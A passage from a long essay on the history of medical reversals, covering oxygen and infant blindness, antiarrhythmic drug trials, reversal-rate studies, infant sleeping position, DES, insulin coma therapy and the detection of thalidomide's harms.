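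The final report also undermined a compromise that was already spreading, which was to keep oxygen at or below 40 percent. New York City's health department had circulated this advice in April 1954. The small trial at Bellevue Hospital led to the same recommendation, because none of the 28 babies in its low-oxygen group had scarring. But if the true risk was 7 percent, as in the cooperative trial, a group of 28 would still have no cases about one time in seven. The cooperative trial found no risk-free concentration above that of ordinary air, and how long a baby spent in oxygen mattered more than the concentration.

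Nurseries widely changed their practice within a year of the announcement, and the epidemic ended. The trial could not show whether limiting oxygen was safe in the first two days, when most deaths of premature babies occur. Researchers later linked the restrictions to extra deaths in that period. Silverman says the 48-hour rule had helped placate the nurses, most of whom strongly resisted giving less oxygen.

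### Drugs that stopped extra heartbeats

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, so that its main pumping chamber sometimes contracts too early. Many people do not notice these extra beats, but heart attack survivors who have them are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that doctors wanted to stop the early beats because they pump too little blood, as the chamber has not yet filled, and because they can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping.

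Doctors could count extra heartbeats on a recording and watch a drug remove them. They expected patients with fewer extra beats to live longer, but no one had tested this. The extra beats were a surrogate outcome, which can mislead in at least two ways. They might be a sign of a badly damaged heart rather than the cause of death, in which case removing them would do no good. Or a drug might remove them but also cause a more serious harm.

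The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Doctors first treated them with encainide, flecainide or moricizine. A doctor in ordinary practice could have counted the patients whose extra beats subsided as successes, and only those patients were then randomly assigned to receive either the drug or a placebo. *Effect of encainide and flecainide on mortality in a randomized trial* (1989) reports that 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had qualified for randomization by March 30, 1989.

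The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early because too many patients were dying. According to the final figures in the medical digest Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients taking either drug had died after an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The death rates were 8.3 percent and 3.5 percent, a difference of about 4.8 percentage points, or one extra death for about every 21 people treated. Allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly be from one in 14 to one in 40.

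A doctor treating 21 such patients would have expected one or two deaths in those 10 months instead of one or none, a difference no doctor could tell from bad luck. The survivors showed no warning signs either, since fainting, heart failure and nonfatal heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups. The harm was an increase in an event already common among such patients, and the doctor's own recordings of the patient's heartbeat showed the drug working.

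### The warning from 1980

Nine years before investigators stopped those drugs, a much smaller trial had produced a similar result. A team led by Cowley gave lorcainide, a related drug, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47 others. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that nine of the lorcainide patients and one of the placebo patients died within six weeks. If lorcainide had no effect on survival, a result at least this unfavorable to the drug would occur in about one in 120 such trials.

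The investigators attributed the deaths to chance. They had designed the trial to measure dangerous heart rhythms, and on that measure lorcainide seemed to work. At six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But half of the lorcainide group had died or left the study by then. If the patients who died had the worst rhythms, the remaining patients would look healthier even if the drug had not helped them. The team nevertheless concluded that lorcainide was effective against irregular heartbeats.

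The manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons, and the investigators did not publish the results until 1993, when they wrote that earlier publication "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead", according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Ten deaths in a lorcainide trial would not have settled whether encainide and flecainide were dangerous, but they would have given other researchers a reason to count deaths sooner. Doctors prescribed drugs of this class widely throughout the 1980s.

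The same review cites Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*, which put the death toll above American combat losses in wars such as Korea and Vietnam. Any such estimate depends on how many people took the drugs and whether they faced the same risk as the trial's patients. The trial measured neither, so the estimate is much less certain than the finding that the drugs killed patients.

Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from the case. Jeremy Howick uses it to argue that trial results should outweigh reasoning about how a drug ought to work. Holman replies that drug companies' financial interests had distorted the evidence, so the case is a poor test of such reasoning in general. His account may explain why so many doctors came to trust the theory, but showing that these drugs were harmful still required counting deaths.

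Such trials can also lead doctors to adopt treatments they had distrusted. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* notes that unexpected trial results restricted the use of flecainide but led to the wide use of beta-blockers, another type of heart drug, in heart failure.

### How often do trials overturn established treatments?

Oxygen and the heart drugs are famous partly because they did such severe harm. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) examined how common medical reversals are. They searched *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017, found 3,017 randomized trials of medical practices, and classed 396 of them (13 percent) as reversals.

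The share of medical practices that fail may be higher or lower than 13 percent. Of the trials in the review, 1,373 tested new treatments, which had no established use to overturn. Among the other 1,644, 24 percent were reversals. But researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. The review also counted trials, not treatments, and even its 20 selected examples include two trials of the same technique, heart bypass surgery without a heart-lung machine. It could not count practices that nobody has tested, however harmful they are.

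The review's definition of failure was also broad, because a trial could count as a reversal if it did not show a statistically significant benefit. One such trial followed 160,921 women to see whether yearly mammograms from about age 40 reduced deaths from breast cancer. The death rate was 17 percent lower in the screened group, but the result was compatible with anything from a 34 percent reduction to a 4 percent increase, so the trial did not prove a benefit or rule one out. Systematic reviews, which combine the results of several studies, confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive about 109. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found no such review for the other 78.

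Some of the same researchers later used similar methods to study single specialties. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) examined three cancer journals, and *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* covered six journals on digestive and liver disease.

| Review | Years | Trials of established practices | Reversals |
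|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, general medicine | 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 (24%) |
| Haslam and colleagues, cancer | 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 (13%) |
| *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* | 2015–2019 | 212 | 52 (25%) |

Among randomized trials of established practices published in journals like these, between an eighth and a quarter count against the practice. The overturned cancer practices had been in use for a median of at least nine years before the trials.

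Randomized trials can be wrong too. In *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, Ruchon, Grad and colleagues (2022) checked 408 trials that an alert service had summarized for family doctors. They found that later evidence had reversed the findings of 35 of them (9 percent) over 12 to 17 years. In 2016 the FDA approved olaratumab for sarcoma, a type of cancer, based on a small randomized trial. Thousands of people received it before a larger trial found in 2019 that it did not help patients live longer.

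### Harm or only no benefit?

Herrera-Perez and colleagues did not publish how many of the 396 practices were harmful. In the reply to reviewers printed with *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, they say that some caused statistically significant harm, but that they had coded these as "negative" along with the rest.

In four of their 20 examples, patients did significantly worse on an outcome that mattered. Automated chest-compression machines left fewer people with good brain function after a cardiac arrest than compressions by hand, eye implants led to poorer vision than drugs, and wearable trackers led to less weight loss. In one of the two bypass trials, more patients had died within five years when surgeons operated without the heart-lung machine than when they used it. In three more examples, the practice did not improve the main outcome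 and caused more complications. Hormone therapy had both benefits and risks, and the other 12 trials mostly found no clear difference. The researchers chose these examples to show a variety of practices, so the proportions may not hold for all 396.

A trial that finds no benefit can still reveal a harmful remedy. Doctors gave stroke patients tight stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial, clots formed in 10 percent of patients with the stockings and 10.5 percent of those without, but 5 percent of those who wore them had adverse events, compared with 1 percent of the others. Treatments aimed at surrogate outcomes, such as tumor size, can also fail. According to a systematic review quoted by Herrera-Perez and colleagues, pumping chemotherapy directly into the liver shrank more tumors than giving it through a vein but did not lengthen survival.

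Companies paid for few of the trials that exposed these failures, and they have little to gain from testing whether their established products work. Industry was the sole funder of 9 percent of the trials behind the reversals, although it funded between 35 and 49 percent of trials in a large American registry from 2006 to 2014.

Howick, Koletsi and colleagues estimated harm more broadly in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*. They sampled systematic reviews published between 2008 and 2021 by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, and examined 1,567 treatments that researchers had compared with a placebo, usual care or nothing. They found statistically significant evidence of harm for 127, or 8 percent. Some of these may still do more good than harm, since the count includes side effects of useful treatments. But the reviews had measured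 harms for only 577 treatments, so the count may also miss harmful ones among the other 990.

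## Why did practice lag behind the evidence?

Nurseries cut back on oxygen within a year of the announcement that it was blinding premature babies. Corrections often take much longer. Books were still advising parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts more than 15 years after researchers had collected figures showing the danger. American doctors kept giving pregnant women the hormone diethylstilbestrol (DES) for 18 years after a large trial found that it did not prevent miscarriage. Psychiatrists put people with schizophrenia into insulin comas from the 1930s to the 1960s, although some of their colleagues doubted the results almost from the start.

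### Babies on their fronts

Babies in the early 1940s usually slept on their backs or sides. In 1944 a New York pathologist named Abramson noticed that two-thirds of infants thought to have suffocated in bed were lying face down, and health officials began warning parents against the position. A year later a pediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet. He also objected that talk of suffocation made grieving parents blame themselves. The campaign soon ended. Woolley had tested one explanation for the deaths, but not whether babies who slept on their fronts died more often.

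*Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) traced advice on sleeping position through 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain. One recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts in 1943, and many did between 1954 and 1988. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended the back in its 1955 edition and the front in 1956. Spock argued that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten one side of its head. Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that choking was more likely. But babies who sleep on their fronts do have rounder heads and sleep longer, and parents who took the advice could see both benefits.

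Sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death, is the sudden, unexplained death of a baby. Parents and doctors could not see that sleeping on the front was dangerous, because well over 99 percent of babies who slept that way survived. To find the danger, someone had to compare the babies who died with similar babies who lived.

By 1970, two teams had examined sleeping position as one of many possible factors in infant deaths. Carpenter studied deaths in London between 1958 and 1961, and Froggatt studied deaths in Northern Ireland between 1965 and 1967. Froggatt doubted his result on sleeping position because it was statistically significant for the position a baby usually slept in but not for the position the baby was found in.

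Gilbert and colleagues pooled the two studies to include more babies and reduce the role of chance. The odds of having slept on the front rather than the back were 2.9 times as high among the babies who died, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 7.5. When they instead compared sleeping on the front with all other positions combined, the difference did not become statistically significant until 1986, when five studies were available. Sleeping on the side is somewhat riskier than sleeping on the back, so grouping the two understated the harm of sleeping on the front.

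The date of 1970 given by Gilbert's team is slightly too early, because Carpenter did not publish separate figures for front and back sleeping until 1972, and then only as a graph. He later gave the team the exact numbers. Even then, two small observational studies with such a wide margin of error might not have persuaded anyone to reverse the advice. They were a good reason to collect more data, but nobody published a study of sleeping position between 1970 and 1986. Several investigators gathered figures in those years but did not publish them until later. The researcher Bergman may have discouraged others. He found that 85 percent of the babies who died in a large American study were on their fronts, and claimed that this was similar to babies in general, but he gave no figures for healthy babies.

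The families who followed the advice also made its harm harder to detect. Parents who take health advice tend to have babies at lower risk for other reasons. While books recommended front sleeping, many of these low-risk babies slept on their fronts, which made the position look safer than it was. After the advice changed, parents like these put their babies on their backs instead. The pooled odds ratio for sudden infant death in front sleepers compared with back sleepers was 2.95 in studies from before the change and 6.9 in later ones. Gilbert and colleagues call this form of selection bias a "healthy adopter" effect. With a less dangerous practice, it could have hidden the harm completely. They also consider other explanations, including that researchers may have been less likely to write up results that contradicted current advice.

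In July 1990 a study of 67 babies who died in the English county of Avon reported that 93 percent had usually slept on their fronts, compared with 58 percent of healthy babies. The British government began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. By 1993–95 only 3 percent of healthy babies in a study of three English regions slept on their fronts. Cot deaths fell by 50 to 70 percent in many countries after similar changes in advice. Gilbert and colleagues found no randomized trial of sleeping position and regard this rapid fall as the strongest evidence that the front position was harmful.

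They estimate that the advice caused about 11,000 infant deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 across the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. The figure for England and Wales assumes that, without the advice, the death rate would have been 0.6 per 1,000 births throughout, as it was in the year after the campaign. An earlier review would have prevented fewer deaths than this, since officials would have needed time to act on it and parents time to change their habits.

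### A useless drug for miscarriage

In the 1940s doctors believed that a shortage of estrogen caused miscarriages, but according to Ibarreta and Swan, in *The DES story*, the shortage results from miscarriage. DES was a cheap, powerful synthetic estrogen. Olive and George Smith, researchers in Boston, gave it to pregnant women and reported higher levels of another hormone, progesterone, and healthier pregnancies. The hormone level was a surrogate outcome, and Herbst (2015), in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment*, notes that their test was later found not to detect progesterone.

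*Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?* (Dieckmann and colleagues, 1953) reported a much better test, run at the University of Chicago. The team gave DES to 840 women, on a schedule the Smiths had suggested, and identical inert tablets to 806 others. The drug did not reduce miscarriages, premature births, deaths around the time of birth or toxemia, a dangerous complication of late pregnancy. When the team presented these results to other specialists, Willard Allen of St. Louis said that his own study of 350 patients had produced almost identical results. George Smith admitted, "We also wish we had given a placebo to our controls." But the Smiths did not change their minds. *DES clinical experiment (prevention of late pregnancy complications), 1949* quotes one of them at the same meeting as still "convinced that it has reduced the complications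 of late pregnancy".

Herbst points out that the Chicago trial studied healthy women, whereas the Smiths had treated women who were bleeding or had lost several pregnancies. A drug could fail in the first group and still help the second. This might excuse a doctor who gave DES only to women at high risk, but manufacturers promoted it much more widely. One advertisement recommended it for "routine prophylaxis in all pregnancies", which was close to the use Dieckmann had tested in Chicago.

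The trial may also have contained evidence of harm. In *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (1978), Brackbill and Berendes reanalyzed Dieckmann's published figures and concluded that DES had significantly increased miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns. Ibarreta and Swan add that the statistical methods were available in 1953. Brackbill and Berendes already knew that DES was dangerous, which may have influenced how they read the data. But in *Oestrogen supplementation, mainly diethylstilbestrol, for preventing miscarriages and other adverse pregnancy outcomes*, a later review of the trials, Bamigboye and Morris also found more babies under 2.5 kilograms among those exposed to DES, and no benefit in preventing miscarriage. Dieckmann's team had asked whether the drug helped, and their finding that it didn't left doctors free to think it was useless but harmless. Doctors who thought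 so had little reason to refuse it to a frightened patient.

Patients asked for DES. In 1952 two doctors, Robinson and Shettles, compared the drug with no treatment and found it ineffective. They wrote that magazines had praised it so often that "it now requires a courageous physician to refuse this medication". They also blamed drug-company literature and the understandable wish to do something for a woman who might lose her baby.

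Warsh (2023) writes that DES began to lose favor among obstetricians after the results of the Chicago trial came out, and that in 1958 a speaker told one of their professional associations that its general acceptance seemed unwarranted. Heinonen (1972), in *Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy*, used market research to estimate that 10,000 to 16,000 girls born in the United States each year between 1960 and 1970 had been exposed before birth. If as many boys were exposed, the total would be roughly 200,000 to 350,000 babies over the period. Herbst cites an estimate of 2 to 4 million American women treated in all, so most of the use would have come before 1960. However, Heinonen's upper limit was 50,000 girls a year, and Herbst believes that use remained heavy in the 1960s. Official opinion changed slowly. Ten years after the trial, the National Academy of Sciences still rated DES "possibly effective",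 according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*.

### The cancer in the daughters

In the late 1960s doctors in Boston diagnosed clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina in eight women in their teens and early twenties. The cancer was rare even in older women, and no one had seen such a cluster in young ones. Herbst and his colleagues interviewed the patients' mothers, and one mother wondered whether the DES she had taken during pregnancy was connected to the disease. The team then compared the patients with 32 matched controls. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the controls' mothers had.

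The harm was distinctive, so eight cases were enough. If each patient had four controls and DES had no effect, each of the seven exposed women would have had a one in five chance of being the patient rather than a control. The probability that all seven were patients would be (1/5)⁷, or about one in 78,000. Herbst published the study in 1971, and a second team confirmed the link within months. That November the FDA told doctors not to use DES in pregnancy.

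Ibarreta and Swan call the discovery a fortunate accident. The cancer occurs in about one in 1,000 exposed daughters, but DES use had been high in Boston because the Smiths had worked there. If the first seven patients had gone to seven different hospitals, each hospital might have recorded one strange case. The cancer also led doctors to examine other exposed daughters, and they found malformations of the uterus and cervix that made infertility and premature birth more likely. These injuries were far more common than the cancer, but without the cancer cases, doctors would probably not have connected them with a drug the patients' mothers had taken twenty years earlier.

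The news did not end the use of DES in pregnancy everywhere. The Dutch health ministry advised against it in 1974, and French authorities added a warning to the label in 1977. Ibarreta and Swan cite reports of use in Spain as late as 1983 and in Mexico, Uganda and Poland in the early 1990s.

Britain was also slow to act, and officials later gave a false account of what had been done. In November 1973 a member of Parliament asked whether pregnant women could still get the drug on the National Health Service. The minister, Keith Joseph, replied that doctors had always been able to prescribe it and knew to be extremely cautious (Hansard, 1973). Yet in May 2025 a health minister said that the government's drug safety committee had written to all doctors in May 1973 to advise against using the drug in pregnancy (Department of Health and Social Care, *Diethylstilbestrol*, 2025). That September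 the medicines regulator admitted that its own similar account was wrong and that use in pregnancy had not stopped until the 1980s (Corker and Kilraine, *Government apologises to DES drug victims after ITV News investigation*). By October the Department of Health and Social Care was saying instead that the 1973 letter had told doctors about the American study and that no British cases were known. The health secretary apologized to the victims in November, but the government said in April 2026 that it had no plans for a public inquiry.

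### Insulin comas

The Viennese psychiatrist Manfred Sakel presented insulin coma therapy in 1933. Staff injected patients with enough insulin to make them lose consciousness from low blood sugar. Many patients first became restless or terrified, and some had seizures. After about three hours, staff ended the coma with sugar, given by mouth, tube or injection. They repeated this six mornings a week for around 30 sessions. Freudenthal and Moncrieff (2021), in *‘A landmark in psychiatric progress’?*, found contemporary estimates of the death rate that ranged from 0.5 to 4.5 percent. Animal studies and autopsies showed that the comas also destroyed brain cells, and that more comas destroyed more cells.

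Sakel claimed that 70 percent of his first hundred or so patients with recent schizophrenia recovered completely. A Canadian hospital discharged 82 percent of 108 patients who received insulin in 1937 and 1938, compared with 47 percent of 322 patients from the five years before it adopted the treatment. But many other things could have changed at the hospital, and one psychiatrist noted that an "enthusiastic therapist" might send patients home sooner. A study of 330 patients in New York State found no difference between those who had insulin and those who did not. In another early American study, insulin comas did no better than ordinary care, a placebo procedure or comas induced with barbiturates.

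The 1944 edition of the leading British psychiatry textbook reflected this disagreement. It said that the only sound test was to give insulin to one of two closely similar groups, but it also called the treatment a considerable advance.

In 1953 Harold Bourne, a junior doctor, attacked the treatment in a *Lancet* paper called "The insulin myth". He argued that most studies were small and lacked proper controls and blinding, and that psychiatrists did not agree on what counted as schizophrenia or recovery. He wrote that insulin might hasten an improvement that would have happened anyway, but that electroshock could do that at least as well, and that the benefit might come from the attention patients received. Freudenthal and Moncrieff show that earlier critics had made most of these points, though less fully and less forcefully.

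*The Lancet* published 14 replies to Bourne, nine of them broadly critical. Several writers described patients they had seen improve. William Sargant, a prominent advocate of physical treatments, accused Bourne of leaving out favorable studies. He conceded that insulin was not a specific treatment for schizophrenia but called it "the best we have available at present" for many patients in the early stages. William Mayer-Gross, another leading supporter, acknowledged the severe criticism of the data but said most clinicians had refused to give up the method.

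Five letters supported Bourne. Richard Hunter, a psychiatrist at Guy's Hospital in London, wrote that physical treatments made patients forgetful, less spontaneous and easier to manage, and that doctors mistook these changes for success. A colleague then wrote to assure readers that insulin remained a standard procedure at Guy's. Bourne left for a post in New Zealand in 1955. He later said that the paper had made him unemployable in any self-respecting psychiatric department, but also that he had wanted to get his family away from the threat of nuclear war in Europe.

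### The barbiturate trial

Brian Ackner and his colleagues published a randomized trial of 50 patients in 1957. They used insulin to put one group into comas and barbiturates for the other, so both groups received the nursing care that a course of comas required. If insulin had a specific effect on schizophrenia, the insulin group should have done better, but the two groups had the same results.

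Ackner's team concluded that insulin was not the specific therapeutic agent, but said they could not judge the value of the whole coma regime. Testing the regime would have required another group without comas. The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect of insulin. If insulin had raised the recovery rate from 40 to 60 percent, a trial with 25 patients in each group would have had less than a one in three chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

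Supporters used the first of these limits to defend the treatment. Mayer-Gross and his coauthors replied in their 1960 textbook that nobody had seriously claimed insulin was a specific remedy. Freudenthal and Moncrieff find this unconvincing. Many psychiatrists had believed that insulin acted on the disease itself, and if the benefit came only from care and attention, it could not justify a treatment that killed some patients.

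### Did the trials end insulin comas?

Most historians credit the randomized trials, and Ackner's in particular, with showing psychiatrists that insulin did not work. Some treat the end of its use as the start of evidence-based medicine. The psychiatrist Michael Shepherd thought evidence had nothing to do with why psychiatrists stopped using it. He compared his colleagues to a shoal of fish following the lights of the more fashionable new drugs.

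Freudenthal and Moncrieff reject both accounts as incomplete. Doubts about insulin prompted researchers to run the trials. *Insulin Coma Therapy*, for example, compared 89 patients treated between 1951 and 1954 with closely matched controls, and the controls did slightly better. Bourne reported in *Insulin Coma in Decline* (1958) that disillusion had spread steadily over the previous four years, so it began before Ackner's trial. But hospitals adopted chlorpromazine, the drug that replaced many lobotomies, during the same period, so the timing does not distinguish the effect of the criticism from that of the drug.

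The trials of chlorpromazine gave no clear reason to switch either. In one published in 1956, patients on the drug did slightly better than those given insulin comas, but the difference was not statistically significant. The investigators still recommended chlorpromazine as the first choice, partly because insulin was more dangerous, more unpleasant for patients and harder on nurses. Of two later trials, one showed no difference between the treatments. In the other, which had 15 to 18 patients in each group, there were fewer relapses after insulin.

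Doctors who used insulin give some support to Shepherd's view. Gibson, who worked in an insulin unit in Newcastle from 1956 to 1959, recalled in *Insulin coma therapy* (2014) that about half the patients had a complete remission. But these patients were in their first attack, and so were the most likely to recover without insulin. Gibson still believed that the comas had worked, and said that insulin units closed because the new drugs were effective, cheap and long-lasting. He found it inconceivable that so many psychiatrists could have failed for 25 years to notice that the treatment had no effect. Another psychiatrist, who called himself a "committed deep insulin coma man", remembered finally accepting that the effects were not specific to insulin and that chlorpromazine gave equally good results.

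The trials did influence some people. The 1962 edition of the leading British textbook cited Ackner's study and recommended that doctors stop using insulin. In Vienna, however, insulin treatment continued despite the trials and the new antipsychotic drugs. Heiss (2025), in *In the shadow of the “psychopharmacological revolution”*, counted insulin treatments in the records of the university clinic where Sakel had worked, and found 95 in 1951, 58 in 1959 and 16 in 1968. The clinic had used the new drugs since the early 1950s, and its doctors could read the same journals as those at its counterpart in Zurich, which stopped insulin treatment at the end of the 1950s. Heiss attributes the difference mainly to the Vienna clinic's director, Hans Hoff, who had helped develop the therapy in the 1930s and considered it proven. Hoff died in 1969, and the treatment ended around 1970.

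Trials seem to have confirmed a decline that was already under way and strengthened the skeptics' case. Once the drugs were available, believers could stop using the remedy without admitting that they had been wrong.

### What would have shortened the delays?

No one brought together the studies on babies' sleeping position until 1988. A review in the 1970s could have saved many lives, because putting a baby on its back cost nothing and parents switched quickly once officials told them to.

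A regulator could have shortened the delay by requiring proof that DES worked. Another review would probably have done less to stop its use, because the Chicago results were already in a leading journal and Dieckmann had presented them to the specialists who most needed to hear them. Many doctors disregarded the results or decided that they did not apply to their own patients. The FDA finally acted because of the cancer, without waiting for a better way to prevent miscarriage.

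Many psychiatrists accepted the evidence against insulin coma therapy only once they had another treatment to offer. Earlier trials might have helped, but several of Bourne's critics had already granted that the data were poor and defended the treatment because they saw no alternative. Replacing it spared patients the comas but did not correct the belief that had justified them. In 1969 the British textbook that had told doctors to stop using insulin called it "a landmark in psychiatric progress", while warning that psychiatrists were now prescribing the new drugs too enthusiastically and too indiscriminately.

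## How did warnings from individual doctors lead to action?

A handful of unusual cancers led the FDA to warn doctors against DES in 1971. Ten years earlier, a few doctors in different countries had worked out that thalidomide, a popular sedative, was injuring children before birth. Firms sold it in 46 countries. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, estimates that more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations.

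### Why thalidomide seemed so safe

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in late 1957 as Contergan. Most sleeping pills of the time could kill in an overdose. Grünenthal's scientists reported in 1956 that 5,000 mg of thalidomide per kilogram of body weight did not kill mice, whereas 300 mg of phenobarbital per kilogram killed half of them.

The mice survived because they absorbed very little of the drug, which barely dissolves in water. Botting (2002), in *The History of Thalidomide*, points out that the scientists never measured how much had reached the animals' blood. In 1960, George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British licensee, Distillers, suggested that poor absorption might explain the result. He later gave mice a finely ground form in sugar solution, similar to a syrup that Grünenthal was selling for children, and found it highly toxic.

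The early human trials were no better. One doctor gave the drug to 300 patients without a placebo group and did not report how long they took it. The claim about overdoses held up fairly well in people. Distillers told doctors about a 70-year-old man who swallowed 21 tablets, slept for 12 hours and woke only a little drowsy. But surviving one large dose is a surrogate outcome for safety, and it could not show the effects of months of use on an adult or of a single tablet on an embryo. Nobody had given thalidomide to a pregnant animal before it went on sale, although by 1954 the developer of a rival sedative had bred rats on his drug and examined the offspring.

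At least some people at Grünenthal trusted the drug with their own families. *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (Ruthenberg, 2016) describes an employee who gave it to his pregnant wife before the launch. Their daughter was born without ears at Christmas 1956.

### Reports of nerve damage

In April 1959 Grünenthal began to hear from doctors and pharmacists about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and dizziness. That October a neurologist named Voss, who had diagnosed nerve damage in three patients who had taken Contergan for a year, wrote to ask whether the drug might be responsible. The company answered that "no such side effects have come to our notice".

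Voss could not make the company act, but he presented his cases to other neurologists at a congress in April 1960. Two weeks earlier, Heinrich Mückter, Grünenthal's chief scientist, had written in an internal document that reports of side effects were increasing and that the company must do everything to keep Contergan from becoming prescription-only. The drug brought in almost half of the company's turnover that year. Mückter received a share of the price of every package, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*.

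Another neurologist, Frenkel, wrote a paper on 20 patients. He refused when Grünenthal's representatives tried to persuade him to withdraw or delay it, but the paper did not appear until May 1961. By then a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, had described four cases in the *British Medical Journal* of December 31, 1960. At least 1,300 cases were known by the end of May, and Grünenthal finally applied to have the drug restricted to prescription.

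It took so long partly because doctors reported their suspicions to the manufacturer, Grünenthal. Only the company could see how many reports there were, and it had told Voss there were none.

### Frances Kelsey and the 60-day rule

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. The next month her supervisors gave her the American application for thalidomide because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy for a beginner. The law then let a company start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey could stop the 60-day count by declaring the application incomplete, but she had to list its deficiencies. She and her colleagues kept finding the application incomplete, and the company kept resubmitting it, but she never formally rejected the drug.

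In a memoir published by the FDA, Kelsey recalls that the chemist and the pharmacologist who reviewed the application also found problems. The file contained about 30 doctors' reports, many of them "more testimonials than scientific studies". In early 1961 she came across Florence's letter. Joseph Murray, who represented Merrell, the American company, had also seen it but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. After a trip to Europe he told her that the nerve damage was not particularly serious and might be due to poor diet.

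In May Kelsey wrote to Murray that the company had apparently known of the nerve damage and had "not forthrightly disclosed" it. Murray called Kelsey's supervisor to complain that the letter was "somewhat libelous", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The supervisor backed Kelsey.

She then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. During the Second World War she had studied the malaria drug quinine in rabbits and learned that fetuses could not break it down as adults did. She reasoned that if thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves within months, it might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months. She had no evidence that it did, and she was not thinking of missing limbs. Merrell had tested the drug only in late pregnancy. The company declined to do another study but offered to add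 a warning to the label.

At a meeting in September 1961, Murray argued that the drug was so widely used that someone would already have noticed any problem in pregnancy. Doctors in Germany had noticed an epidemic of limb defects but had not connected it with the drug. A month before the meeting, the Hamburg pediatrician Widukind Lenz had estimated that severe defects of the long bones were ten times as common in his city as before.

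### McBride in Sydney

William McBride, who ran one of the largest obstetric practices in Sydney, gave thalidomide to a woman whose severe vomiting threatened her pregnancy. The vomiting stopped, so he made the drug his usual remedy for morning sickness. On May 4, 1961, he delivered a baby with severely malformed arms and a blocked bowel. Five days later he wrote to Distillers to praise the drug. He delivered a second such baby on May 24 and a third on June 8, and all three babies died.

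He had never seen the condition before in seven years at a hospital with 4,000 births a year. He went through the three mothers' records and found that he had given each of them thalidomide. He then reread Florence's letter and wondered what a drug that damaged nerves might do if it crossed the placenta.

McBride had authority over his own prescriptions and some influence at his hospital, which stopped using thalidomide that June. He had none over the manufacturer. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects*, an excerpt from a book by Jennifer Vanderbes, recounts that the local sales manager found his theory preposterous. Like Murray, the manager thought that doctors in countries where the drug had been on sale for years would have noticed. A professor of pharmacology twice declined to test the drug on animals because he thought the evidence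 too thin. According to Botting, the warning did not reach Distillers in London until November 21, more than five months after McBride raised it. McBride's letter to *The Lancet*, *Thalidomide and congenital abnormalities*, appeared on December 16, after the drug had left the British market. (He was later found guilty of scientific fraud over another drug.)

### Lenz in Hamburg

Lenz had spent months interviewing the parents of affected children, helped by Karl Schulte-Hillen, whose own child was affected. The first parent Lenz asked about new drugs gave him a list of ten that did not include Contergan. People easily forgot taking a sedative that seemed harmless. Schulte-Hillen's wife had taken one or two tablets around the time of her father's funeral, but did not remember them at first.

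On November 11 and 12, 1961, two families in a row mentioned Contergan. The second father suspected it because he had read that the tablets could damage nerves. So the neurologists' warnings about a different injury in adults had helped direct suspicion toward the drug in Washington, Sydney and Hamburg.

Lenz telephoned Mückter on November 15 and wrote to the company the next day. He argued that continuing to sell the drug while waiting for proof was indefensible, and that the company should withdraw it until someone had shown it to be safe. At a pediatricians' meeting that weekend, he called for the withdrawal of a drug he did not name, warning that each month's delay would injure dozens more babies.

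Grünenthal's representatives came to Hamburg on November 20 and demanded Lenz's records. The next day they warned him of legal consequences if he made false accusations. On November 24 they met him again with state health officials present, repeatedly interrupted him, and agreed only to a label warning against use in pregnancy. After they left, the officials decided a label warning was not enough and arranged to tell local health departments to stop sales. A newspaper published Lenz's suspicion on Sunday, November 26, and Grünenthal withdrew Contergan the next day.

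Lenz told the officials that he had not definitively proved his case. By then he had found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy, according to Sydney University Press. Even if half of all pregnant women had been taking the drug, a random group of 46 would include 41 or more users only about once in 45 million tries. Selective memory was a more serious worry than chance, since a mother questioned closely about a malformed child may recall tablets that other mothers forget. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, still had doubts. Some women who took the drug had healthy children, and some mothers of affected children said they had never taken it.

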